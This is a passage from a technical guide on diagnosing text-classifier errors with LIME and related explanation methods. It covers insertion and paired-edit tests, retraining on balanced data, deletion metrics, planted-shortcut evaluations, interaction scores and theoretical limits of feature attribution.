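A word with a high insertion rate may still cause few errors if it is rare. If "great" opens only 4% of real questions, a rate of 35% would mean that it causes errors on about 1.4% of all questions, assuming that natural uses of the word have the same effect as inserted ones. Inserting the word must also leave the gold label unchanged. Adding "great" before a question usually does, but adding "try" to a strategy may turn it into something that annotators would call a hint. People who have not seen the classifier's output should label a sample of the edited utterances.

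### Pairs that differ only in the suspected cue

With paired edits, a writer can reword each utterance to add or remove the cue, so that both versions sound natural and keep the same gold label. For instance, "Try drawing the triangle first" and "Start by drawing the triangle" suggest the same strategy, but only one contains "try". The cue's effect can be measured by comparing the number of pairs in which only the version with the cue is misclassified with the number in which only the version without it is. Counting every pair whose predicted label changes is not enough, because rewording can change the output in either direction. Suppose that, of 60 pairs, 18 are misclassified only with the cue and 4 only without it. The cue then raises the error rate by $(18-4)/60$, or 23 percentage points. If it had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

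Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this test. They studied BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for natural language inference, where each input is a pair of sentences. The steps were:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
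2. A statistical test keeps patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the training data and again in another part.
3. A screening step checks whether the classifier outputs that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning, and a different language model checks the result.
5. The researchers measure how far the probability of the associated label falls. The pattern counts as a cause if the average fall is more than 3 percentage points and statistically significant.

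Ten patterns passed the statistical test. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, and the results were the same for all three random seeds. One pattern, in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", multiplied the odds of a label by ten in the training data, but neither classifier relied on it. Word counts in the training data can therefore suggest a cause but not confirm it. Three other patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa, so a cause found in one classifier may not apply to another trained on the same data.

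The researchers also tested sentiment words on two sets of film reviews, and none of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect. The researchers consider this the right result, because sentiment words are legitimate evidence of sentiment. BERT may still use such words, since an edit that keeps a review positive has to leave or add other signs of approval, such as "superb" in place of "excellent", and BERT probably treats them alike. Paired edits show whether the classifier depends on particular wording when the meaning stays the same, which is usually what someone looking for a shortcut wants to know.

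Small effects should be interpreted cautiously because some edits may have changed the text's correct label. In a check of 100 edited texts, 94 kept their gold label. If the other six really changed category and the classifier correctly recognized this, the average probability could fall by around 5 points even if the classifier used no shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that an edit cannot keep everything else about the text the same. When several patterns occurred together, the language model removed them together, so the measured fall is an upper limit on each pattern's effect. The researchers did not test LIME, but their procedure could also start from words that LIME ranks highly.

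### Changing the training data

None of these three tests shows where the classifier learned to rely on the word. If it learned this from the training data, changing those data should reduce the errors. For "try", the developer could add strategies that contain the word and hints that do not to the training data, until the word is equally common in both categories. The test data must stay unchanged, because removing "try" from them would remove the errors without improving the classifier.

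Errors also vary between training runs, so both versions need several seeds. Suppose five classifiers trained on the original data mislabel 22, 25, 19, 24 and 20 strategies as hints, and five trained on the balanced data mislabel 13, 16, 12, 15 and 14. The averages are 22 and 14, a clear improvement. With only one run of each, the difference could have been anywhere from 3 to 13 errors. Training another set of classifiers with the same number of randomly chosen additions would show whether the improvement came from balancing the word or from the extra examples.

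Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns they had confirmed to retrain their classifiers. In the version that worked best for BERT, they trained a small auxiliary model on the patterns alone, which left the main model to learn what the patterns could not explain. They also gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. Average accuracy rose from about 52% to 65% on HANS, a test set in which shared vocabulary often points to the wrong answer. These results had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by no more than 1.2 points.

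A failed repair does not prove that the diagnosis was wrong. When the researchers retrained only BERT's classification head on balanced data, performance on the inference task did not improve, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3.4 points. For toxic comments, the same method raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 59% to 72%. The researchers suggest that retraining the head alone could not correct the inference errors caused by sentence patterns.

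A successful repair is the best evidence that a cue in the data contributes to a confusion pair. It is weaker evidence of what caused any single past error, since retraining might have corrected that error anyway. The developer should also compare macro-F1 before and after the repair, because a classifier that has stopped using "try" may miss real hints.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers who evaluate LIME cannot run all of these tests for every explanation. Most use automatic measures based on deletion. Let $f$ be the probability of the predicted category, $x$ the full text and $e$ the set of words that the explanation ranks highest. Then

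$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus e),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(e)$$

where $x\setminus e$ is the text without those words and $f(e)$ is the probability when only those words remain. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should lower the probability. It has low sufficiency, because the important words alone should keep the probability high.

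For "Great, why five?", the explanation {Great} has a comprehensiveness of 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Its sufficiency is 0.60 − 0.85 = −0.25, because "Great" alone scores higher as an affirmation than the full utterance does. The explanation {why} does badly on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of −0.20 and a sufficiency of 0.50.

Neither measure takes the gold category into account. Removing a word may lower the probability of the predicted category only because a third category gains. For an error, the contrast score is a better choice for $f$. It falls from 0.30 to −0.70 when "Great" is removed, and the change of sign shows that the gold category has overtaken the predicted one.

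### LIME against random search

Hase and colleagues used both measures to compare LIME with other methods on BERT classifiers, averaging over explanations that covered 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. Among methods that give each token a score, LIME was the best. They also tried random search, which draws many sets of tokens at random, computes the measure for each and keeps the best set. All methods had the same limit, typically 1,000 passes through the network. The results below are for classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning, in percentage points:

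| Dataset | Sufficiency, LIME (lower is better) | Sufficiency, random search | Comprehensiveness, LIME (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.0 | −1.5 | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| BoolQ | 2.2 | −0.6 | 52.0 | 55.8 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.1 | −17.1 | 47.6 | 42.8 |
| FEVER | −0.2 | −1.5 | 33.9 | 32.5 |
| MultiRC | −5.2 | −7.4 | 39.8 | 35.3 |

The researchers repeated the comparison on classifiers they had also trained on partly masked texts. Across both kinds of classifier, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, but LIME did better on comprehensiveness in seven of ten.

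The nine losses are less damaging than they seem, because outside SNLI, LIME was never more than 3 points behind on sufficiency. SNLI's texts are short, so each has few possible explanations. There are only 190 ways to keep two tokens out of 20, and a few hundred random draws cover most of them. The other four datasets pair a question or claim with a longer document, where random draws cover a much smaller share of the possible explanations.

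Random search also has the advantage of optimising the measure used to compare the methods, whereas LIME estimates each word's average effect. However, random search returns a set of words without the sign or size of each word's effect, so it does not show which words favoured the gold category.

For utterances of up to 12 words, however, the result suggests a better way to find the words to test. A developer who has already scored every combination of an utterance's words can look up the smallest set of deletions that produces the gold label, without running more queries or relying on the surrogate. In the worked example, that set is {Great}.

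### Limits of the two measures

Both measures depend on the classifier's scores for incomplete texts, which may be unlike its training data. When classifiers were trained on partly masked texts, the best comprehensiveness that random search could find was lower on every dataset, by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues explain that texts unlike a classifier's training data can more easily push its confidence to 0 or 1. A high score can therefore partly reflect how the classifier reacts to incomplete texts.

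The scores also depend on how many words a classifier uses. Suppose one classifier relies entirely on "great", while another adds 0.1 to its output for each of ten words. Removing the top word lowers the first classifier's output from 1 to 0 and the second's from 1 to 0.9, even if both explanations are perfectly faithful. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) demonstrates this problem for both measures. The measures are suitable for comparing explanations of one classifier, but not for determining whether LIME works better on RoBERTa than on BERT.

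Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also miss biases in the explanation methods. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 20-token sequences with random labels, so the classifiers had no pattern to learn and performed at chance level. They then recorded which token each of six explanation methods, including LIME, ranked highest. For every combination of method, model and dataset, the choices had patterns that random noise could not explain, such as a preference for certain positions or punctuation marks. Neither metric revealed these biases.

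Some of the patterns may come from the classifiers and others from the explanation methods. Either way, a word that ranks high in many errors is not necessarily evidence for a category. Even if a classifier separates hints from strategies no better than chance, its LIME weights may look consistent.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

A stricter way to evaluate LIME is to train a classifier whose decisive words are known. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added invented tokens to copies of real texts and labelled the copies according to those tokens. The copies enlarged each training set by 20%. To confirm that the classifier had learned this shortcut, they tested it on texts that all contained the tokens. BERT was at least 99.7% accurate, compared with 50% for a BERT trained without the shortcut.

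They planted three kinds of shortcut in two sets of film reviews and one of toxic comments. In the simplest, a single token gave the label. In the second, the token counted only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens decided the label. The table shows precision, the share of planted tokens at the top of the ranking, as a range over the three datasets:

| Method on BERT | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
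|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 3,000 texts | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, best version | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |

LIME almost always found a single decisive token but often missed part of a pair. A method that found only one token of each pair would score 0.50. The best method, gradient length, measures how much the output changes when a token's vector changes slightly. It is never negative, so it can identify an influential word but not which category the word favours. On an older type of network, its precision was only about 0.5 for most of the shortcuts.

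LIME's results depended heavily on its settings. For single tokens in the toxic comments, its precision was 0.67 with 100 perturbed texts, the default in Interpreto, and 0.98 with 1,000. Using 3,000 helped little more. Replacing removed words with the tokenizer's unknown-word token worked better than using the mask token in most cases, and deleting them was worse on average than either. The researchers suggest this was because the unknown-word token had appeared during their BERT's fine-tuning, partly because the training randomly dropped words. A classifier trained without randomly dropped words may not show the same advantage, so it is worth testing the replacement on the classifier being diagnosed.

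These results come from one training run per setting, on tasks with two categories. Planted tokens that fully determine the label are much easier targets than a word like "try", which only makes one category more likely.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested subtler shortcuts by editing film reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. When the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, putting the name linked to the opposite sentiment into a test review lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points. A cue that is rare in the training data can therefore still cause many errors in the texts that contain it.

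The researchers compared the scores each method gave to the planted name and to a random name in the same review. LIME separated the two names about as well as the researchers' method, which traces the contributions of individual attention heads, and better than integrated gradients. The researchers' method put the two names' scores further apart relative to their spread, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off that will work on new reviews. It also needs one pass through the network instead of LIME's 3,000. But in testing all three methods, the researchers already knew which words to compare, which a developer wouldn't know.

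### Whether people notice the fault

Finding the right word helps only if someone recognises it as a problem. In the 2016 experiment with wolves and huskies, most participants noticed the snow after seeing LIME's explanations. Adebayo and colleagues tested a harder case in which participants did not know what kind of fault to look for. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before.

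LIME was not among the explanations. One group saw SmoothGrad, a gradient method that highlights parts of the image. Others saw the importance of named concepts, the most influential training images, or only the predictions. For faulty classifiers, the median ratings were:

| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
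| Concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but only the group that saw concepts clearly rejected the faulty classifiers, and only when warned. The researchers also found false alarms when they added a hospital tag to an image, as the four gradient methods they tested tended to highlight the tag even if the classifier did not rely on it. When an image lacked the tag, its explanation gave little sign of the fault. LIME has the same limit with text, since it cannot give a weight to a shortcut that is absent from the utterance.

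*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable towards using explanations to find unknown shortcuts, and argues that some methods may be effective. It proposes a score for how much the explanations from a classifier with a shortcut differ from those of a classifier without one. But a person may not notice a difference that can be measured, and developers rarely have a shortcut-free classifier for comparison.

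### The hate and counter-speech evaluation

Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024), in *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*, tested LIME on text both automatically and with people. They fine-tuned BERT to detect counter-speech (replies that oppose hateful messages), using one dataset of YouTube comments and another of Twitter replies. For LIME and two other explanation methods, they removed the four highest-ranked tokens one at a time and recorded the change in probability.

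LIME did best of the three methods. Removing its top tokens usually lowered the probability, while removing those chosen by integrated gradients or GlobEnc, an attention-based method, often raised it. On the Twitter replies, the median correlation between a token's score and the change in probability was −0.54 for LIME, −0.39 for GlobEnc and −0.16 for integrated gradients. A value of −1 would mean that higher scores always went with proportionally larger falls. The typical change was still close to zero for all three methods, possibly because other words carried the same meaning.

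Participants also rated the explanations on five qualities, including how understandable and trustworthy they were. LIME's explanations had the highest average rating on all five, between 2.7 and 3.4 out of 5. Their lead over integrated gradients was statistically significant on four qualities, though only narrowly on two.

In a separate task, participants guessed the classifier's output for five comments. Their accuracy was at least 12.9 points higher with explanations than without, and integrated gradients helped 2.9 points more than LIME. But they were most confident without an explanation and least confident with integrated gradients. Some of the gain may come from practice, since participants always judged the comments without explanations before seeing any. The classifier had labelled all five comments correctly, so the task does not show whether LIME helps people find errors.

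The group has since tried building the explanation into the classifier. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate how well each adjective in a list describes a text, then trained a small classifier on the ratings. The classifier averaged a macro-F1 of 0.69 across five datasets and beat the latest published results on four of them. The adjectives show which qualities led to a prediction, but not which words in the text led to the ratings.

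### Why the results differ

Studies seem to disagree about LIME partly because they compared it with different methods. LIME was the best scoring method for Hase and colleagues but clearly behind gradient length for Bastings and colleagues. Hase and colleagues left out gradient length and instead summed the numbers in each token's gradient, which lets positive and negative values cancel. Bastings and colleagues tested the average of the same numbers, which gives the same ranking, and its precision on BERT was never above 0.46. LIME therefore beat a weak version of the gradient method in Hase and colleagues' tests.

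Deletion tests also favor LIME, because it computes its weights from texts with missing words. If a classifier reacts oddly to such texts, LIME's weights will reflect that, and the deletion test will score them highly for it. Tests with planted shortcuts are fairer in this respect, because the training data determine the right answer. LIME still did better than integrated gradients in most of those comparisons, so the choice of measure does not fully explain its advantage over that method.

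The results of the studies with people depend on whether a fault is recognizable as one, which none of the automatic measures cover. Snow in the background looks like a bad reason to label an animal a wolf, but an ordinary word such as "try" looks like a sensible reason for either "hint" or "strategy". Insertion tests and paired edits don't require anyone to find the word suspicious, so it makes sense to run them on the highest-ranked words of a confusion pair even when those words seem reasonable.

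## Causes of failure that word weights do not show

LIME usually identifies a word to test as the cause of an error, but some errors don't come from any single word in the utterance. The classifier may respond to a combination of words or mishandle their order, the decisive evidence may lie outside the utterance, or the training data may contain too few examples of the category. Finding the cause in these cases takes other methods, even though LIME still returns word weights.

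### Words that count only together

Suppose two classifiers score "Try again" for the category "hint". An additive classifier adds 0.5 for each word present. A strict classifier gives 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise. With equally weighted masks, LIME assigns each word a weight of 0.5 for both classifiers. But deleting "try" lowers the additive classifier's score to 0.5 and the strict classifier's to 0. The word weights do not show this difference, although R-squared suggests it, at 1 for the additive classifier and 0.67 for the strict one.

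The analysis by Mardaoui and Garreau explains how the weights shrink when a category needs more words together. Let $\alpha_p$ be the average kernel weight of the perturbed texts, with a zero for every text that lacks any of $p$ particular words. The regression has one equation for each word. Subtracting the equation of an unneeded word $k$ from that of a needed word $j$ gives

$$\beta_j-\beta_k=\frac{\alpha_p-\alpha_{p+1}}{\alpha_1-\alpha_2}\approx\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

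For a wide kernel, the approximation on the right gives the earlier values of 1, 0.5 and 0.3 for one, two and three needed words. At the default kernel width, the middle expression gives about 1, 0.63 and 0.43 for a long utterance, because the kernel weights nearly complete texts more heavily.

If "why", "don't" and "you" each have a weight of 0.3 for "suggestion", the classifier may be adding up three moderate cues, or it may recognise only the whole phrase. Deleting one of the words from the original utterance shows which. The score falls by about 0.3 in the first case and by about 1 in the second.

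### Negation

LIME can reveal some failures with negation, because a weight near zero for "not" is a useful warning that the classifier may be ignoring the word. Suppose a classifier labels "I'm not angry" as anger because it ignores "not". The weights for anger are then about 1 for "angry" and 0 for "not". A classifier that handles the negation correctly gives a high anger score only if "angry" is present and "not" is absent, so with a wide kernel its weights are about +0.5 for "angry" and −0.5 for "not".

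LIME's word weights can hide the effect of a double negative. Suppose a classifier labels "You never fail to help" as joy, and its score for joy is 1 if the text contains both "never" and "fail" or neither, and 0 otherwise. The score is $1-z_1-z_2+2z_1z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 1 if "never" and "fail" respectively are present and 0 if they are removed. Because LIME's weights are linear in the score, each word's weight relative to the other words is −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0 with a wide kernel, and −1 + 2 × 0.634, or about +0.27, at the default width. LIME therefore shows either no effect or a moderate positive one, although each word lowers the score from 1 to 0 when the other is missing.

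*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words one by one assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", but masking "never" turns the prediction negative. Someone who relied on the weights might conclude that the classifier had wrongly learned to treat "never" as positive, when it had handled the double negative correctly.

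### Interaction scores

An interaction score measures how far the joint effect of two words departs from the sum of their separate effects. With the rest of the utterance unchanged, the score for words $a$ and $b$ is

$$I_{ab}=s(\text{both})-s(a\text{ only})-s(b\text{ only})+s(\text{neither})$$

The interaction score is 0 for the additive classifier, 1 for the strict one and 2 for the double negative. In "Great, why five?", the interaction between "Great" and "why" for the category "question" is 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.80 + 0.20 = −0.35. Adding a term for this pair to the surrogate raises its R-squared from 0.89 to 0.998 when all masks are weighted equally.

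An utterance of 20 words has 190 pairs of words, and a developer can fit a term for each pair using LIME's 5,000 stored texts, without running the classifier again. Extra terms always improve the fit on the texts used to compute them, so the developer should set some perturbed texts aside for testing. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) note in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that, to their knowledge, LIME implementations do not set texts aside and can therefore overfit when they use few texts.

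Larger combinations soon become too numerous to list, so SPEX assumes that only a few of them matter. It chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal, and works out from the scores which combinations had an effect. Kang and colleagues tested it on a DistilBERT model fine-tuned for sentiment, using 160 reviews, and on a language model that answered questions. They measured faithfulness by how well an explanation method predicted the model's output for 10,000 random masks per input. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score words or sentences separately, including LIME.

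By its researchers' formula, SPEX needs roughly 20,000 texts for a 32-word utterance, four times LIME's default. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) reduces this number about tenfold by fitting decision trees to the model's scores and extracting the combinations from the trees. This method assumes that when a large combination of words matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. A perfectly balanced double negative breaks that pattern because neither word has an effect on average. For short utterances, a regression that includes every small combination is simpler, and Kang and colleagues consider it feasible.

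Researchers also used SPEX to investigate an error by GPT-4o mini. In a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Asked whether "You should not pull the lever" is true, the model wrongly chose "false" 92.1% of the time. In the SHAP results, the two occurrences of "trolley" had the largest weights towards the wrong answer. SPEX found that both occurrences acted in combination with "pulling" and "lever", and the researchers suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle. This is one case, and rewording the puzzle would test the suggestion.

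### Phrases and rules

Treating a phrase as one unit is a simpler way to capture some combinations of words. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users group words themselves and plots how the score changes as they delete or insert the groups. Participants in a user study rated the resulting explanations as more useful than those of two automatic methods, but this does not show that the explanations were more faithful. If a classifier responds only to the full phrase "why don't you", grouping gives the phrase a weight of about 1 instead of 0.3 for each word. Grouping does not help with the double negative "never fail", because removing both words together leaves the score unchanged, so the phrase gets a weight of zero.

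In 2018, the creators of LIME proposed Anchors, which returns a rule instead of weights. An anchor is a set of words $A$ that is enough to keep the prediction the same in most perturbed texts $x'$:

$$P\big(\text{prediction for } x' = \text{prediction for } x \mid A \text{ is present in } x'\big)\ge 0.95$$

In "Great, why five?", the set {Great} is an anchor for affirmation because the classifier outputs "affirmation" for all four masks that keep the word. In "You never fail to help", "never" and "fail" are an anchor together but not separately. The anchor therefore identifies the combination that LIME's weights obscure. It doesn't show how strongly each word affects the score or what kept the gold category's score low, so it complements the contrast weights.

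### Word order

LIME deletes words but never moves them, so "can" comes before "you" in every perturbed version of "Can you try that" that contains both words. Suppose a classifier trained on transcripts without punctuation labels this utterance as a suggestion, as it would "You can try that". The classifier may be ignoring word order, but the weights for "can", "you" and "try" would look reasonable. Even when LIME ranks two words highly, the list does not show that their order matters.

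*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a game in which a player draws items one at a time. A hat is worth three points, but only if it comes after a bag, and a pair of gloves is worth two under the same condition. Three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves, drawn in that order, are worth nothing. Removing items doesn't put a hat after the bag or make a pair of gloves, so every subset is also worth nothing and all the Shapley values are zero. LIME's weights would be zero for the same reason.

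OrdShap reorders the items as well as removing them, and scores each item at each position. An item's average score over all positions measures the effect of the item itself, and the slope of a line fitted through its scores measures how that effect changes as the item moves later. In the example, these scores show that the hats and the bag matter.

Randomly reordering the words of an utterance produces mostly nonsense, which the classifier may score arbitrarily. A few natural reorderings written by hand are easier to interpret. If the classifier gives "Can you try that" and "You can try that" nearly the same scores, it is probably ignoring the order of the words.

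### Evidence missing from the utterance

LIME perturbs a text by removing words, so it cannot assign a weight to a cue that the text lacks. For example, a classifier might label the question "you want to try that one" as a suggestion because the transcript omits the question mark. LIME can show which words favoured "suggestion", but not that a question mark would have corrected the prediction. Running the classifier again with the question mark added tests this.

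The missing evidence may also be in another turn. After a request, "okay" accepts it, and during a story, "okay" only shows that someone is listening. A classifier that receives the word alone cannot tell these uses apart. The results of Ghosal and colleagues show how much this matters for different tasks. The table gives macro-F1 for RoBERTa on isolated utterances and for their version that also tracks the dialogue and its speakers:

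| Task | Utterance alone | With the dialogue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue acts in everyday conversation | 75.6% | 82.2% | +6.6 |
| Emotions in everyday conversation | 40.0% | 45.2% | +5.2 |
| Strategies of people asking for a donation | 60.4% | 62.0% | +1.7 |
| Replies of the people they ask | 51.7% | 49.2% | −2.5 |

Access to the dialogue therefore does not always help, and errors on the replies probably need another explanation. On other tasks, part of the gain may come from a shortcut. In the travel and restaurant dialogues, users tend to keep the same intent until the system has dealt with their request, and in the acted conversations, the same emotion often continues from one turn to the next. A classifier can therefore repeat the previous label and be right, but fail when the speaker changes topic or mood. If LIME alters only the final utterance, its weights cannot reveal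 this shortcut, but replacing the earlier turns while keeping that utterance the same can.

Most text classifiers receive no information about tone of voice. Noble and Maraev give an example from Switchboard in which one speaker says "That means you're a real cook," and the other laughs and replies "Oh, is that what it means." The reply is worded like a question, but its gold label is "downplayer", a response that plays down a compliment. Noble and Maraev say future classifiers should use laughter, intonation and hesitations, and cite earlier work in which intonation improved the recognition of dialogue acts.

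To check whether missing evidence caused an error, annotators can first label the utterance using only the input the classifier received. They then read the earlier turns or listen to the recording and label it again. If most of them switch from the predicted label to the gold label, the classifier probably lacked the evidence it needed.

### Scarce examples and poorly separated categories

When a classifier has barely learned a category, LIME may spread small weights over many words. Overlapping labels or many weak cues can produce the same pattern, so the weights alone don't identify the cause. One test for a shortage of examples is to train on a quarter, a half and all of the data. If recall for the gold category still rises steeply between half and all of the data, more examples would probably help.

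Further pretraining on unlabelled conversation can reduce errors without more labels, a remedy that no list of word weights would suggest. Noble and Maraev pretrained BERT further on transcripts of telephone conversations and meetings before fine-tuning it on Switchboard. Accuracy rose only from 76.6% to 77.4%, but macro-F1 rose from 36.8% to 47.8%. The labelled examples were the same, so many errors on rare dialogue acts must have come partly from BERT's limited exposure to conversation.

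To trace an error to particular training examples, a developer can remove a group of them, retrain the classifier with several seeds and compare the contrast scores. If $T$ is the group, its influence on utterance $x$ is

$$\text{influence}(T)=s_{\text{trained with } T}(x)-s_{\text{trained without } T}(x)$$

Suppose a classifier mislabels the strategy "Try drawing the triangle" as a hint, with an average contrast score of 0.8. If retraining without twelve hints that begin with "Try drawing" lowers the average to −0.3, those examples contributed to the error. Influence functions use gradients to estimate such effects without retraining, but the estimates are only approximate for large networks. Near-duplicates complicate both approaches, because removing one copy may change nothing while another remains. The 2025 ProxySPEX study looked for such joint effects by finding combinations of training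 images that influence a prediction, but it did not test this on conversation.

The classifier's internal vectors can help a developer tell whether an error comes from too few training examples or from poor separation between categories. The developer can take the vector of a misclassified strategy and find the nearest training utterances. If even the nearest strategies are far away, the training data may not cover this kind of utterance. If hints and strategies are mixed together nearby, the network has not separated the two categories there. Fine-tuning tends to move utterances with the same predicted label closer together, so the neighbours of an error will often have the label that the classifier wrongly predicted. Vectors from the network before fine-tuning provide a useful comparison.

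A probe is a small classifier trained on the network's vectors while the network stays fixed. If a probe can separate hints from strategies in new utterances, the vectors contain the distinction and the fault may lie in the classification head. This may be why Ravuru and Srivastava's head-only retraining helped on toxic comments but not on inference. ProxySPEX can measure interactions between attention heads inside the network. Butler used it to choose which heads to remove on a question-answering task, and removing them did less damage than removing heads chosen by scoring each one separately.

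### What the impossibility theorems cover

Several theorems limit what feature weights can reveal. The one in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and the model's average output on a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate functions of the features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions, but LIME does not, so the theorem does not cover it.

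The theorem concerns a user who wants to infer from the scores how the output would respond to a change in one feature. It measures the user's success by sensitivity, the share of real effects that the user detects, and specificity, the share of non-effects that the user correctly dismisses. In the worst case, for any rule based only on the scores,

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

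Random guessing achieves a total of 1. The proof uses the fact that a complete method's scores depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the input. One can give a feature any score by changing the model only away from the input. A score of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that changing the feature has no effect, and a positive score doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature raises the output.

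This is a worst-case result for flexible models whose features can take many values. LIME either keeps or deletes each word, so its features have only two values and the proof does not directly apply. But the additive and strict classifiers for "Try again" have a similar problem, since they have the same word weights but respond differently to a deletion.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. LIME and two gradient methods did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The version of LIME in these tests added random noise to numbers, so the results are not direct evidence about the version for text, which deletes words.

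A theorem by Han and colleagues does apply to LIME. They show that LIME and seven other methods each fit a simple model, the surrogate, to the classifier's behaviour in some neighbourhood of the input. If the classifier is more complex than the surrogate, an explanation that fits one neighbourhood well always fits some other neighbourhood badly. How badly depends on how far the classifier is from the best possible surrogate. For the strict classifier, any choice of intercept and two word weights is wrong by at least 0.25 on at least one of the four possible texts. Weights that predict the effects of deletions well may therefore predict the effects of insertions or paraphrases poorly.

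In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of possible models by more than the prediction alone does. Without further assumptions, gradient explanations are not informative about differentiable functions, and neither SHAP nor Anchors is informative about decision trees. The researchers treat LIME as an approximation to a gradient, which fits their setting of tabular data better than it fits text, where the smallest change is a whole word. Explanations become informative if the model is simple enough, such as a shallow tree, or if the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Repeating LIME on several paraphrases of an utterance is a practical way to check a small region.

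Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model directly on changed inputs. Replacement and insertion tests do this for single words. For a broader question, such as whether natural rewordings ever change the label, the developer can test a random sample of rewordings. If 10% of rewordings change the label, a sample of 30 has about a 4% chance of missing them all.
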